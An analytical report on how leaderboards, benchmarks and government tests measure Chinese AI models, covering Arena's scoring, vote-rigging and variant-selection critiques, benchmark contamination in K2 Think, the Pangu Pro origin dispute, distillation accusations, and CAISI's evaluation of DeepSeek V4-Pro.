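Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, since some face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that the chance of model i beating model j is

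P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 2 in 60% of votes. Arena's software finds the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most likely. It can rank two models that voters have never compared directly, as long as the models share an opponent or a longer chain of opponents connects them.

Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, in which a model's score R is 400 × log₁₀ π plus a constant. On this scale, which Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, also use, the formula becomes

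P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

In late November 2026 the leading model for text, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1488. The chance of a user preferring Gemini was

1 / (1 + 10^((1488 − 1527)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.80) ≈ 0.56

Ignoring ties, users would choose Gemini about 56 times in 100 and Kimi 44 times, although Kimi was 22nd in the ranking.

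Each score has a margin of error that shrinks as votes accumulate. Kimi K3's was ±4 points after 45,000 votes, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was ±10 after 4,300. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the range of ranks a model could hold within these margins.

### The adjustment for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that created Arena, introduced "style control" (LMSYS 2024), the adjustment that Lambert and Brand relied on. It adjusts for the length of an answer and the number of headers, bold phrases and lists in it.

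The method adds these features to the Bradley-Terry calculation and estimates how much an extra header or a longer answer helps a model win on average. It attributes that part of the model's success to style and bases the adjusted score on the rest. If two models were equally strong but one wrote longer answers, the method would attribute that model's extra wins to length.

The adjustment can correct only for measured features, and these four do not include flattery or a friendly tone. It can also unfairly lower a model's score when its answers are longer because they are more complete.

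According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to unadjusted scores for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes on search differently. In May 2026 it used the same technique to correct two other biases in votes from a new kind of comparison held partway through a chat. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using.

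### Meta's two versions of Maverick

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025 and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta had earned this rank with a different version from the one people could download, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had tuned for conversation.

Arena responded within days, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to people, and that Meta had not interpreted the rules as Arena expected. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that anyone could read the answers. It also added the Hugging Face version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

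By 12 April the released version was 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Metas Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Meta had not clearly broken any rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, but had not warned that the free version would perform differently. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, said the company experimented with all kinds of custom variants.

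The fall from second place to 32nd makes the released model look worse than it was, because second place was misleading and 32nd was about right. Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so 32nd was roughly in the top sixth. The Decoder cautioned that score differences were often tiny, and that some old Qwen models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page gives a similar rank based on benchmarks, 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked when Maverick came out.

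Meta is an American company, but any developer, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Arena could run the released weights itself, which made the substitution easy to expose. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, Arena would have had to trust that it was ranking the same model Meta sold to everyone else.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They studied about two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than closed models did. Cohere therefore had an interest in the result, which the paper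 acknowledges.

Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and publish only the scores they liked. To identify these developers, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the month before Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's leaderboard for images. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origin, but Arena did not dispute them in its reply.

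Testing many variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus some random error, and the developer keeps the variant with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected best of N variants is

- about 1.5 standard deviations above the true score for N = 10
- about 2.0 standard deviations above it for N = 27.

If each variant's score has a margin of error of ±21 points (a standard deviation of about 11), the best of 27 identical models would score about 2.0 standard deviations, or 22 points, too high. In the late November 2026 ranking, an extra 22 points would have moved Kimi K3 from 22nd to fifth.

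Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, then named LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

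Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The paper estimates from simulations that testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, but elsewhere that testing ten adds about 100. The two estimates must rest on different assumptions, because the first implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants and the second about 65. Arena noted that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new users voted on the released model.

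Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, the standard deviation of the error in a variant's score is five or six points, and the highest score among 50 variants will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above their true score, or 11 to 13 points.

But real variants differ, so part of the gain from picking the best one is permanent. If 27 variants had true Arena scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would be about 40 points above the average even after millions of votes. This is a problem for analysts, because a developer that has tried 27 variants on Arena's voters will tend to outrank an equally capable one that has tried a single model. Arena considers such selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, which is reasonable for a company that wants to please its customers.

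### Unequal access to votes and questions

Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, exceeded 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

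Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also said the paper gave the share of open models as 8.8%, when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of the disagreement over the share is about definitions, since the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to nearly 39%.

A model that appears more often in Arena gets a more precise score, and its developer receives more of the questions that Arena's users ask, some of which recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every question sent to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may get only public data or a fifth of the conversations.

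To measure how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Each copy got the same amount of training, but with a different share of examples from Arena. GPT-4o then judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
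|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data raised the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve general knowledge. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result doesn't apply to the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. However, that correlation is across ordinary models, and a model trained for the test might not gain as much with human voters. If the gain carried over fully, it would be worth about 200 Arena points, while only 45 points separated first place from 30th in November 2026. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with the kinds of questions asked on Arena, but the gain on the live leaderboard is probably much smaller.

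Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. This makes models harder to compare over time, because a retired model's score still depends on older questions, while users now ask more about programming and use more languages other than English.

### What Arena changed

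In September 2025, Arena began to label the score of any model that its developer had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary". The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version. These new votes correct scores that were high by chance, which addresses the part of the problem that Arena had acknowledged.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the current rules, which date from April 2026. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use. Arena can list a model up to two weeks before release if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and it removes the model if they differ. The experimental Maverick would not have qualified under these rules. Arena now keeps a public list of all the models it has retired, and it weights votes so that showing a model more often doesn't bias its score.

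Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation was that Arena publish the score of every variant and limit how many a developer can test. Arena did not adopt it. Developers may still test several variants in private and release whichever does best, and the public can't see how many they tried.

### False votes

People other than the developer can also distort the ranking. The system relies on voters not knowing which model they are voting for, but models have recognisable writing habits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that it was possible to tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. In a simulated attack on a copy of Arena's past votes, roughly a thousand false votes were often enough to change the order near the top, and lifting the fifth-placed model to first took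 about 3,100.

The attacker would have to ask far more questions than that, about 200,000 in the last example, because the chosen model appears in only a small share of comparisons. Min and colleagues found an approach that needs fewer questions. Since Arena calculates all the scores together, a vote between two models can also slightly change the position of a third. In their simulations, hundreds of false votes could improve a model's rank.

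Neither team ran its attack on the live site, and both told Arena about the weakness in 2024. Arena said then that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The simulations left out most of Arena's defences, which make a real attack more expensive. Arena already had bot protection, limited how often one person could vote, and discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name. It worked with Huang and colleagues on adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

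These attacks change ranks much more than scores. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the models in seventh to tenth place within two points of each other in one week of November 2026. An attacker could reorder them by changing their scores slightly, but an analyst who looked at the scores would see hardly any difference.

### Chinese models on Arena in late 2026

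In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026 no Chinese model was in the top 20 of Arena's main text leaderboard. IT之家 listed these positions on three of Arena's leaderboards, where a dash means that it gave no rank for the model:

| Model | Developer | Text | Web development | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 22nd (1488) | 23rd (1658) | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 26th (1484) | 21st (1671) | – |
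| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 27th (1483) | 17th (1683) | 24th |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | – | 9th (1752) | 18th |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | – | 22nd (1659) | – |
| Hy4 | Tencent | – | 26th (1650) | 21st |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | – | – | 30th |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the web development leaderboard with 1822 points, 70 more than Qwen4-Max, so users would prefer Claude's websites to Qwen's about 60% of the time. The agent leaderboard ranks models that carry out tasks with software tools, based less on votes than on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished files or have to ask again. Fable 5.2 led it with a net improvement of 27.4%, against 7.3% for Qwen4-Max.

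A model's rank on the text leaderboard can fall quickly without any change in the model. At the start of August, Qwen 3.8 Max entered in fifth place, 13 points behind the leader, and IT之家 wrote that the gap with the best foreign models was continuing to narrow. By late November it was 26th and 43 points behind. Its own score had dropped by 12 points, but most of the change came from new American models at the top. *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) lists Kimi K3 in 16th place in mid-October, with 1488 points. Six weeks later it had the same score but was 22nd.

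Qwen's fall looks much smaller when measured by win rate. Users would have preferred the leader to Qwen about 52% of the time in August and 56% in November.

### Preference and hard tasks

A win rate of 56% doesn't show that Chinese models are nearly as capable as the best American ones. Many Arena questions are easy enough for any strong model, so votes on them depend on tone, layout and taste. When a question is very hard, many voters can't tell which answer is right.

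Arena's own data give an idea of how much this matters. In November 2025 it introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level questions, which made up only 5.5% of the total. Suppose one model wins 80% of those questions against a rival, and the two are equally popular on everything else. Its overall win rate would be

(0.055 × 0.80) + (0.945 × 0.50) ≈ 0.517

This is worth about 11 points on the main leaderboard. On the expert questions alone, the same model would be about 240 points ahead.

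The late November results fit this explanation. No OpenAI model was in the top ten for text, but four were in the top ten for web development, where users can see whether a page works. Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor, Kimi K3, were too close to separate on text, but K3.1 Pro was 25 points ahead in web development, well outside the margins of error. An analyst who followed only the text leaderboard would have missed the improvement.

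Benchmarks also put the Chinese models further behind than Arena does. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* that the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, K3.1 Pro, ranked 11th, 18 points behind Fable 5.2. On Arena's text leaderboard, Fable 5.2 ranked only eighth and led K3.1 Pro by just 19 points, so users would prefer Fable 5.2 about 53% of the time. The index and Arena use different units, so the two gaps can't be compared directly.

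Arena's votes and Artificial Analysis's tests both showed DeepSeek V3 taking the lead among open models in December 2024. Two years later, both put American models ahead, but the gap is much smaller in Arena's votes. Those votes may be more useful to a company choosing a chatbot to answer customers' everyday questions. An official who wants to know whether a Chinese model can find security flaws or do scientific research should rely on tests of those tasks.

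## K2 Think, Pangu Pro and releases built on another developer's model

Benchmarks and votes measure a model, but analysts often use the results to judge the laboratory or country that released it. This is risky when the developer started from someone else's work. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and release it under a new name, as the large number of Qwen derivatives shows. A developer can also train its own model on answers generated by a rival's model.

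### K2 Think's claims

In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati technology company G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) claimed in a press release that it outperformed flagship reasoning models 20 times larger. DeepSeek V3.1 is about that size, with 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the difference in computation is much smaller than the difference in size.

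Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) disclosed in *K2-Think* that they built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which they chose because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning. They first trained it on worked solutions from a public dataset, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, whose name indicates that another model wrote the solutions. They then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics examination that DeepSeek had used for R1, the model scored about 79% after the first stage and 86% after the second.

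A separate language model also wrote a plan for each question before K2 Think answered it. K2 Think then wrote three answers, and a language model compared them in pairs to pick the best. These steps raised the AIME score to 91%.

K2 Think's main result was an average of 67.99% on four sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.20% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 64.43% for DeepSeek V3.1.

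### The ETH Zurich re-evaluation

That month, researchers at ETH Zurich disputed the result in *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They found that K2 Think's training data included at least 87 of the 173 questions in the largest test, Omni-MATH-Hard, and about 22% of the questions in the main programming test, so both tests were clearly contaminated.

They also objected that K2 Think had three attempts and an outside model's help, while its rivals had one attempt and no help. Cheng and colleagues had not named the outside model or given its size, so the comparison was not really between a 32-billion-parameter model and larger ones. Cheng's team had also run GPT-OSS at medium instead of high reasoning effort and used outdated versions of some Qwen3 models.

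The overall average made the contamination more important. It counted every question equally, so Omni-MATH-Hard made up 173 of 263 questions, or 66% of the score. The scores that Cheng and colleagues published for each test are enough to recalculate the average without outside help, or with equal weight for each test:

| Model | Average by question | Average by test |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, with outside help | 68.0% | 76.6% |
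| K2 Think, without outside help | 63.6% | 71.8% |
| Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.8% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2% | 78.5% |

Either change alone puts K2 Think behind both larger models. Nvidia's model is the most useful comparison because it also started from a version of Qwen2.5-32B. Without outside help, K2 Think scored slightly lower than Nvidia's model, so the Emirati team had done competent work on another developer's model but had not found a better way to train it.

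Cheng and colleagues made a plainer mistake about programming. They wrote that K2 Think's score of 63.97% was far above GPT-OSS 20B's 42.20%, but their own results table lists GPT-OSS 20B at 73.22%. The 42.20% is the score of a Qwen3 model.

The ETH Zurich researchers also ran K2 Think on MathArena, their benchmark of recent competition problems, and found it competent but weaker than even GPT-OSS 20B. *MathArena* tests models as soon as a competition publishes its questions, which leaves developers little chance to train on them, so these results are more convincing than the overlap count alone. Outsiders could find the overlap because K2 Think's training data were public. They can't run the same check on rivals that keep their data secret.

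A model built on another developer's base model can inherit contamination from it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a test that gave models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-32B still correctly answered 60% of problems from MATH-500, an older benchmark, but only 3.3% from the 2025 AIME. Its training data probably included many of the older problems. K2 Think's reported average did not include MATH-500, so this result doesn't invalidate its scores, but a laboratory that builds on Qwen can't remove such problems from the original training data.

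MBZUAI's next release addressed some of the criticism, though the announcement did not mention ETH Zurich. *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model built on the university's own base model, K2-V2, and new training data that was checked for overlap with the tests. The model scored 90.4% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 81.2% for the original K2 Think.

K2-V2 is much better evidence of the Emirates' own ability than K2 Think was, and an analyst who had dismissed MBZUAI because of K2 Think would have underestimated the university. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model was built from scratch and outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released in 2024. This suggests that MBZUAI could train a good base model by December 2025, but was probably more than a year behind Alibaba. MBZUAI (2026) reports that it released six more models in September 2026, the largest with 375 billion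 parameters, and published their weights, training data and code.

### The Pangu Pro dispute

Cheng and colleagues named their base model, but Huawei said it had trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. Critics used the model's weights to try to show that it had not.

Huawei released Pangu Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had made it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling". Upcycling means copying a smaller model's weights into a larger mixture of experts and continuing the training.

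The method in the paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, is simple. Each layer of a language model has four grids of weights for attention, known as Q, K, V and O. Yoon and colleagues took one grid type at a time and calculated the standard deviation of its weights in every layer, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. This measures how widely the weights are spread. They then rescaled the sequence so that models with generally larger or smaller weights could be compared:

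rescaled σₗ = (σₗ − mean of all σ) / (standard deviation of all σ)

Finally, they calculated the correlation between the two models' sequences. A correlation of 1 means that the spread rises and falls in the same pattern from layer to layer, and 0 means that the patterns are unrelated. For Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B, the average over the four grid types was

(0.867 + 0.928 + 0.939 + 0.973) / 4 ≈ 0.927

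Most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found strong similarities between models already known to be related, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from its own smaller model.

Huawei's code also retained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost. The HonestAGI repository soon disappeared, but sweetsky123 reposted it in *LLM-Fingerprint* with further comparisons. These showed similar patterns in Pangu Pro's bias terms, which are extra numbers added in the attention calculation. Most other open models had stopped using bias terms of this kind. The page also mentioned messages from people claiming to be Huawei whistleblowers, with a note that their identities could not be confirmed.

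Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). This could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights.

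### How far weights can establish origin

HonestAGI's method reduces billions of weights to one number per grid of weights in each layer, so unrelated models can look alike. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared several methods and found that this one gave high scores even to models that different developers had built independently. A score of 0.927 is therefore less remarkable than it looks. Yoon and colleagues also reported correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, and they based their usual range on only a few models.

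However, Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that the method was 99.6% accurate on a benchmark for recognising related models. Both findings can hold if unrelated models score high but related models score higher. The verdict then depends on where the investigator sets the threshold, and the method gives no probability that a particular match arose by chance.

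Zhang and Goldstein's own method does estimate that probability. It uses the embedding table, in which each token has a row of numbers. If two developers start from different random weights, there is no reason for column 50 in one table to match any particular column in the other. But if one model descends from the other, the columns usually still correspond, even after a lot more training. The method takes the tokens that both models use, finds the rotation that best fits one table to the other, and measures how close this rotation is to a simple reordering of columns. If c is the closeness and n the number of columns, the probability of such a close match by chance is at most about

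p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! allows for all the possible column orders.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this on a small Qwen model with 896 columns. They deleted its embedding table, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The closeness was 325.9, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The test shows that changing the tokenizer need not hide a model's origin, which is relevant to the dispute because Pangu Pro and Qwen use different tokenizers.

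They included Pangu Pro in a wider comparison of 25 models but listed its origin as unclear, and they cautioned that their method was not designed to accuse anyone. Another method, described in *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026), correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated pairs of models. Anyone can apply these newer methods to Pangu Pro because its weights are public.

Comparisons can also give weak results even when a model's origin is known. Cisco (2026) studied 22 of Nvidia's Nemotron models with documented Qwen origins. Qwen models made up 20.9% of their closest matches, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. The difference is real but too small to identify the origin of a single model.

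The Pangu dispute established that the two models had similar weight statistics and that Huawei had reused some of Alibaba's code, but not that Huawei had reused the weights, though researchers outside HonestAGI have also suggested a Qwen origin. Huawei could provide much better evidence by releasing copies of the model saved early in training, which would help show whether training started from random numbers or from Qwen's weights.

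Alibaba's licence allowed others to modify Qwen2.5-14B, so the more important question for an analyst is what Pangu Pro showed about Huawei's chips. Huawei presented it as the first large model built entirely on its Ascend processors. If Huawei started from Qwen, Pangu Pro does not show that the company could train a model of this quality from scratch. But Huawei also reported training on 13 trillion tokens. If that is true, the chips handled a very large training run whether or not Huawei started from Qwen.

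### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese laboratories

A developer can also build on a model whose weights it can't download. In distillation, it sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The answers may include worked reasoning, or grades for attempts by the developer's model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but many forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models.

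The accusation that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train R1 dates from January 2025, and DeepSeek denied having done so deliberately. Anthropic made more detailed accusations against three Chinese companies in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China:

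| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools as an agent |

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish those records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since it campaigns for export controls and used the post to defend them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the line between illicit copying and standard industry practice is blurred.

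The White House took up the accusation in April, warning of distillation on an "industrial scale". By July the Treasury secretary was threatening sanctions. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying".

The number of exchanges reveals little about how much the Chinese companies gained. Suppose each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, a generous guess. The total would be

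16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

This is about 0.5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so the companies must have got most of their models' general knowledge elsewhere. But the later stages of training need far less data. K2 Think's reinforcement learning used fewer than 92,000 problems, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have made a noticeable difference to a particular skill.

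### What a distilled model shows

Anthropic argues that distillation makes Chinese laboratories seem more capable than they are. It says people see their rapid progress and conclude that export controls have failed, when much of that progress comes from American models. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that distillation is like teaching pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. But she also attributed much of the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind it.

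The opposing view is that a model's capabilities matter regardless of their origin. If an open-weight model can find a way to break into a browser, the browser's users are just as exposed even if the model learned some of its skills from Claude. This view is clearly right when assessing an immediate threat.

Neaher's criticism doesn't contradict this view, because testing a model on new problems that its developer could not have seen can show whether it has learned a skill or only how to pass familiar tests.

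Anthropic's argument is harder to test because it concerns the laboratory, and no test of a finished model can show how the laboratory would have done without help. The argument matters most for forecasts, because a laboratory that depends on distillation may fall behind if it loses access to the best American models, while one that can create the same skills itself will keep improving.

Chinese laboratories may well not lose access, however. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is typical, Chinese laboratories can start learning from an American model almost as soon as it goes on sale. They can't distil a model that its developer keeps private, so the greatest risk to them is that American companies stop selling their best models.

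## DeepSeek V4 Pro as scored by its developer and by the US government

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 and reported benchmark scores about level with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old. CAISI, the US government's testing unit, evaluated the model that month using problems that developers had not seen. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but judged it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

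DeepSeek's own estimate of a three-to-six-month lag fell between these two figures. The Next Web found the admission unusual for a launch announcement and suggested that DeepSeek was either being honest or lowering expectations before outsiders tested the model. An analyst who read DeepSeek's text would have come closer to CAISI's result than one who looked only at DeepSeek's scores.

### Where the two sets of benchmarks differed

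CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, and the table shows seven of them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, on the same day as V4-Pro.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
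| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Overall score | All five fields | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

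The other two benchmarks were also competition mathematics, and all four models scored at least 92% on both.

In CAISI's measurements, V4-Pro was far behind Opus 4.6 on the three hardest benchmarks (PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2), averaging 41% against 56%. On the other six, V4-Pro averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2%. The measurements therefore support DeepSeek's claim to have caught up with Opus 4.6 only if the three hardest benchmarks are excluded.

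DeepSeek's report did not include any of the three, and DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. A developer can end up with a flattering selection without being dishonest. Customers want to see scores on tests they recognise, and by the time a test is well known, most developers have worked on the skills it measures. Many models then score so high that the test can hardly distinguish a good model from a better one.

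On the two software tests, V4-Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, and 34 points behind on PortBench. Hard tests reveal differences that easier ones hide, which is a likelier explanation for the uneven gap than contamination. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same scores as V4-Pro on both tests, and V4-Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI later described as public. These results still can't rule out some contamination.

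CAISI was also selective in one chart, which contrasts DeepSeek's benchmarks with CAISI's own. It omits the CAISI benchmarks on which V4-Pro did not lag, so the full table is a better guide.

### How CAISI turned the results into months

CAISI combined the benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

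p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI used software to search for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. Not every model had to be tested on every benchmark.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). A fixed difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI reports ability in points, and 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5's lead over V4-Pro was 460 points:

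3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

Take a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, which means odds of 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task

12.5 / (12.5 + 1) ≈ 93%

of the time. If V4-Pro solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 solves it about 58% of the time.

These numbers are larger than the scores in the table suggest because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, for instance, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were only about five times V4-Pro's. Suppose V4-Pro solves 91% of the easy tasks in a test, 50% of the medium ones and 1% of the hard ones. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99%, 93% and 11%. If the test has equal numbers of each kind, the averages are 47% and 68%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds are only a little more than twice V4-Pro's.

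CAISI's later reports describe the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds, which is nearly the same and matches Arena's scale. But point gaps on the two scales can't be compared, because Arena's scores come from voters' preferences.

The overall score also depends on CAISI's weighting, which counts the five fields equally and the benchmarks within each field equally. If we apply this rule to the nine benchmarks V4-Pro was tested on, the three mathematics tests share a fifth of the weight, while CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 get a fifth each and PortBench gets a tenth. These last three, where V4-Pro did worst, therefore carry half the weight. V4-Pro's average percentage score was 14 points below GPT-5.5's when every benchmark counts equally and 20 points below when every field does.

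Weighting each field equally is sensible, because otherwise the result would depend on how many mathematics tests CAISI ran. But someone who cared mostly about science or mathematics could reasonably give those fields more weight and get a smaller gap. The formula also gives each model a single ability for all kinds of task. V4-Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and no better than GPT-5.4 mini at hacking, so 800 points describes it poorly in both fields.

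To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI plotted the scores of the best American and Chinese models by release date and drew a trend line for each country. The American line was about eight months ahead. CAISI included only models that companies had released to the public, so the lag behind the best unreleased model would be at least as long.

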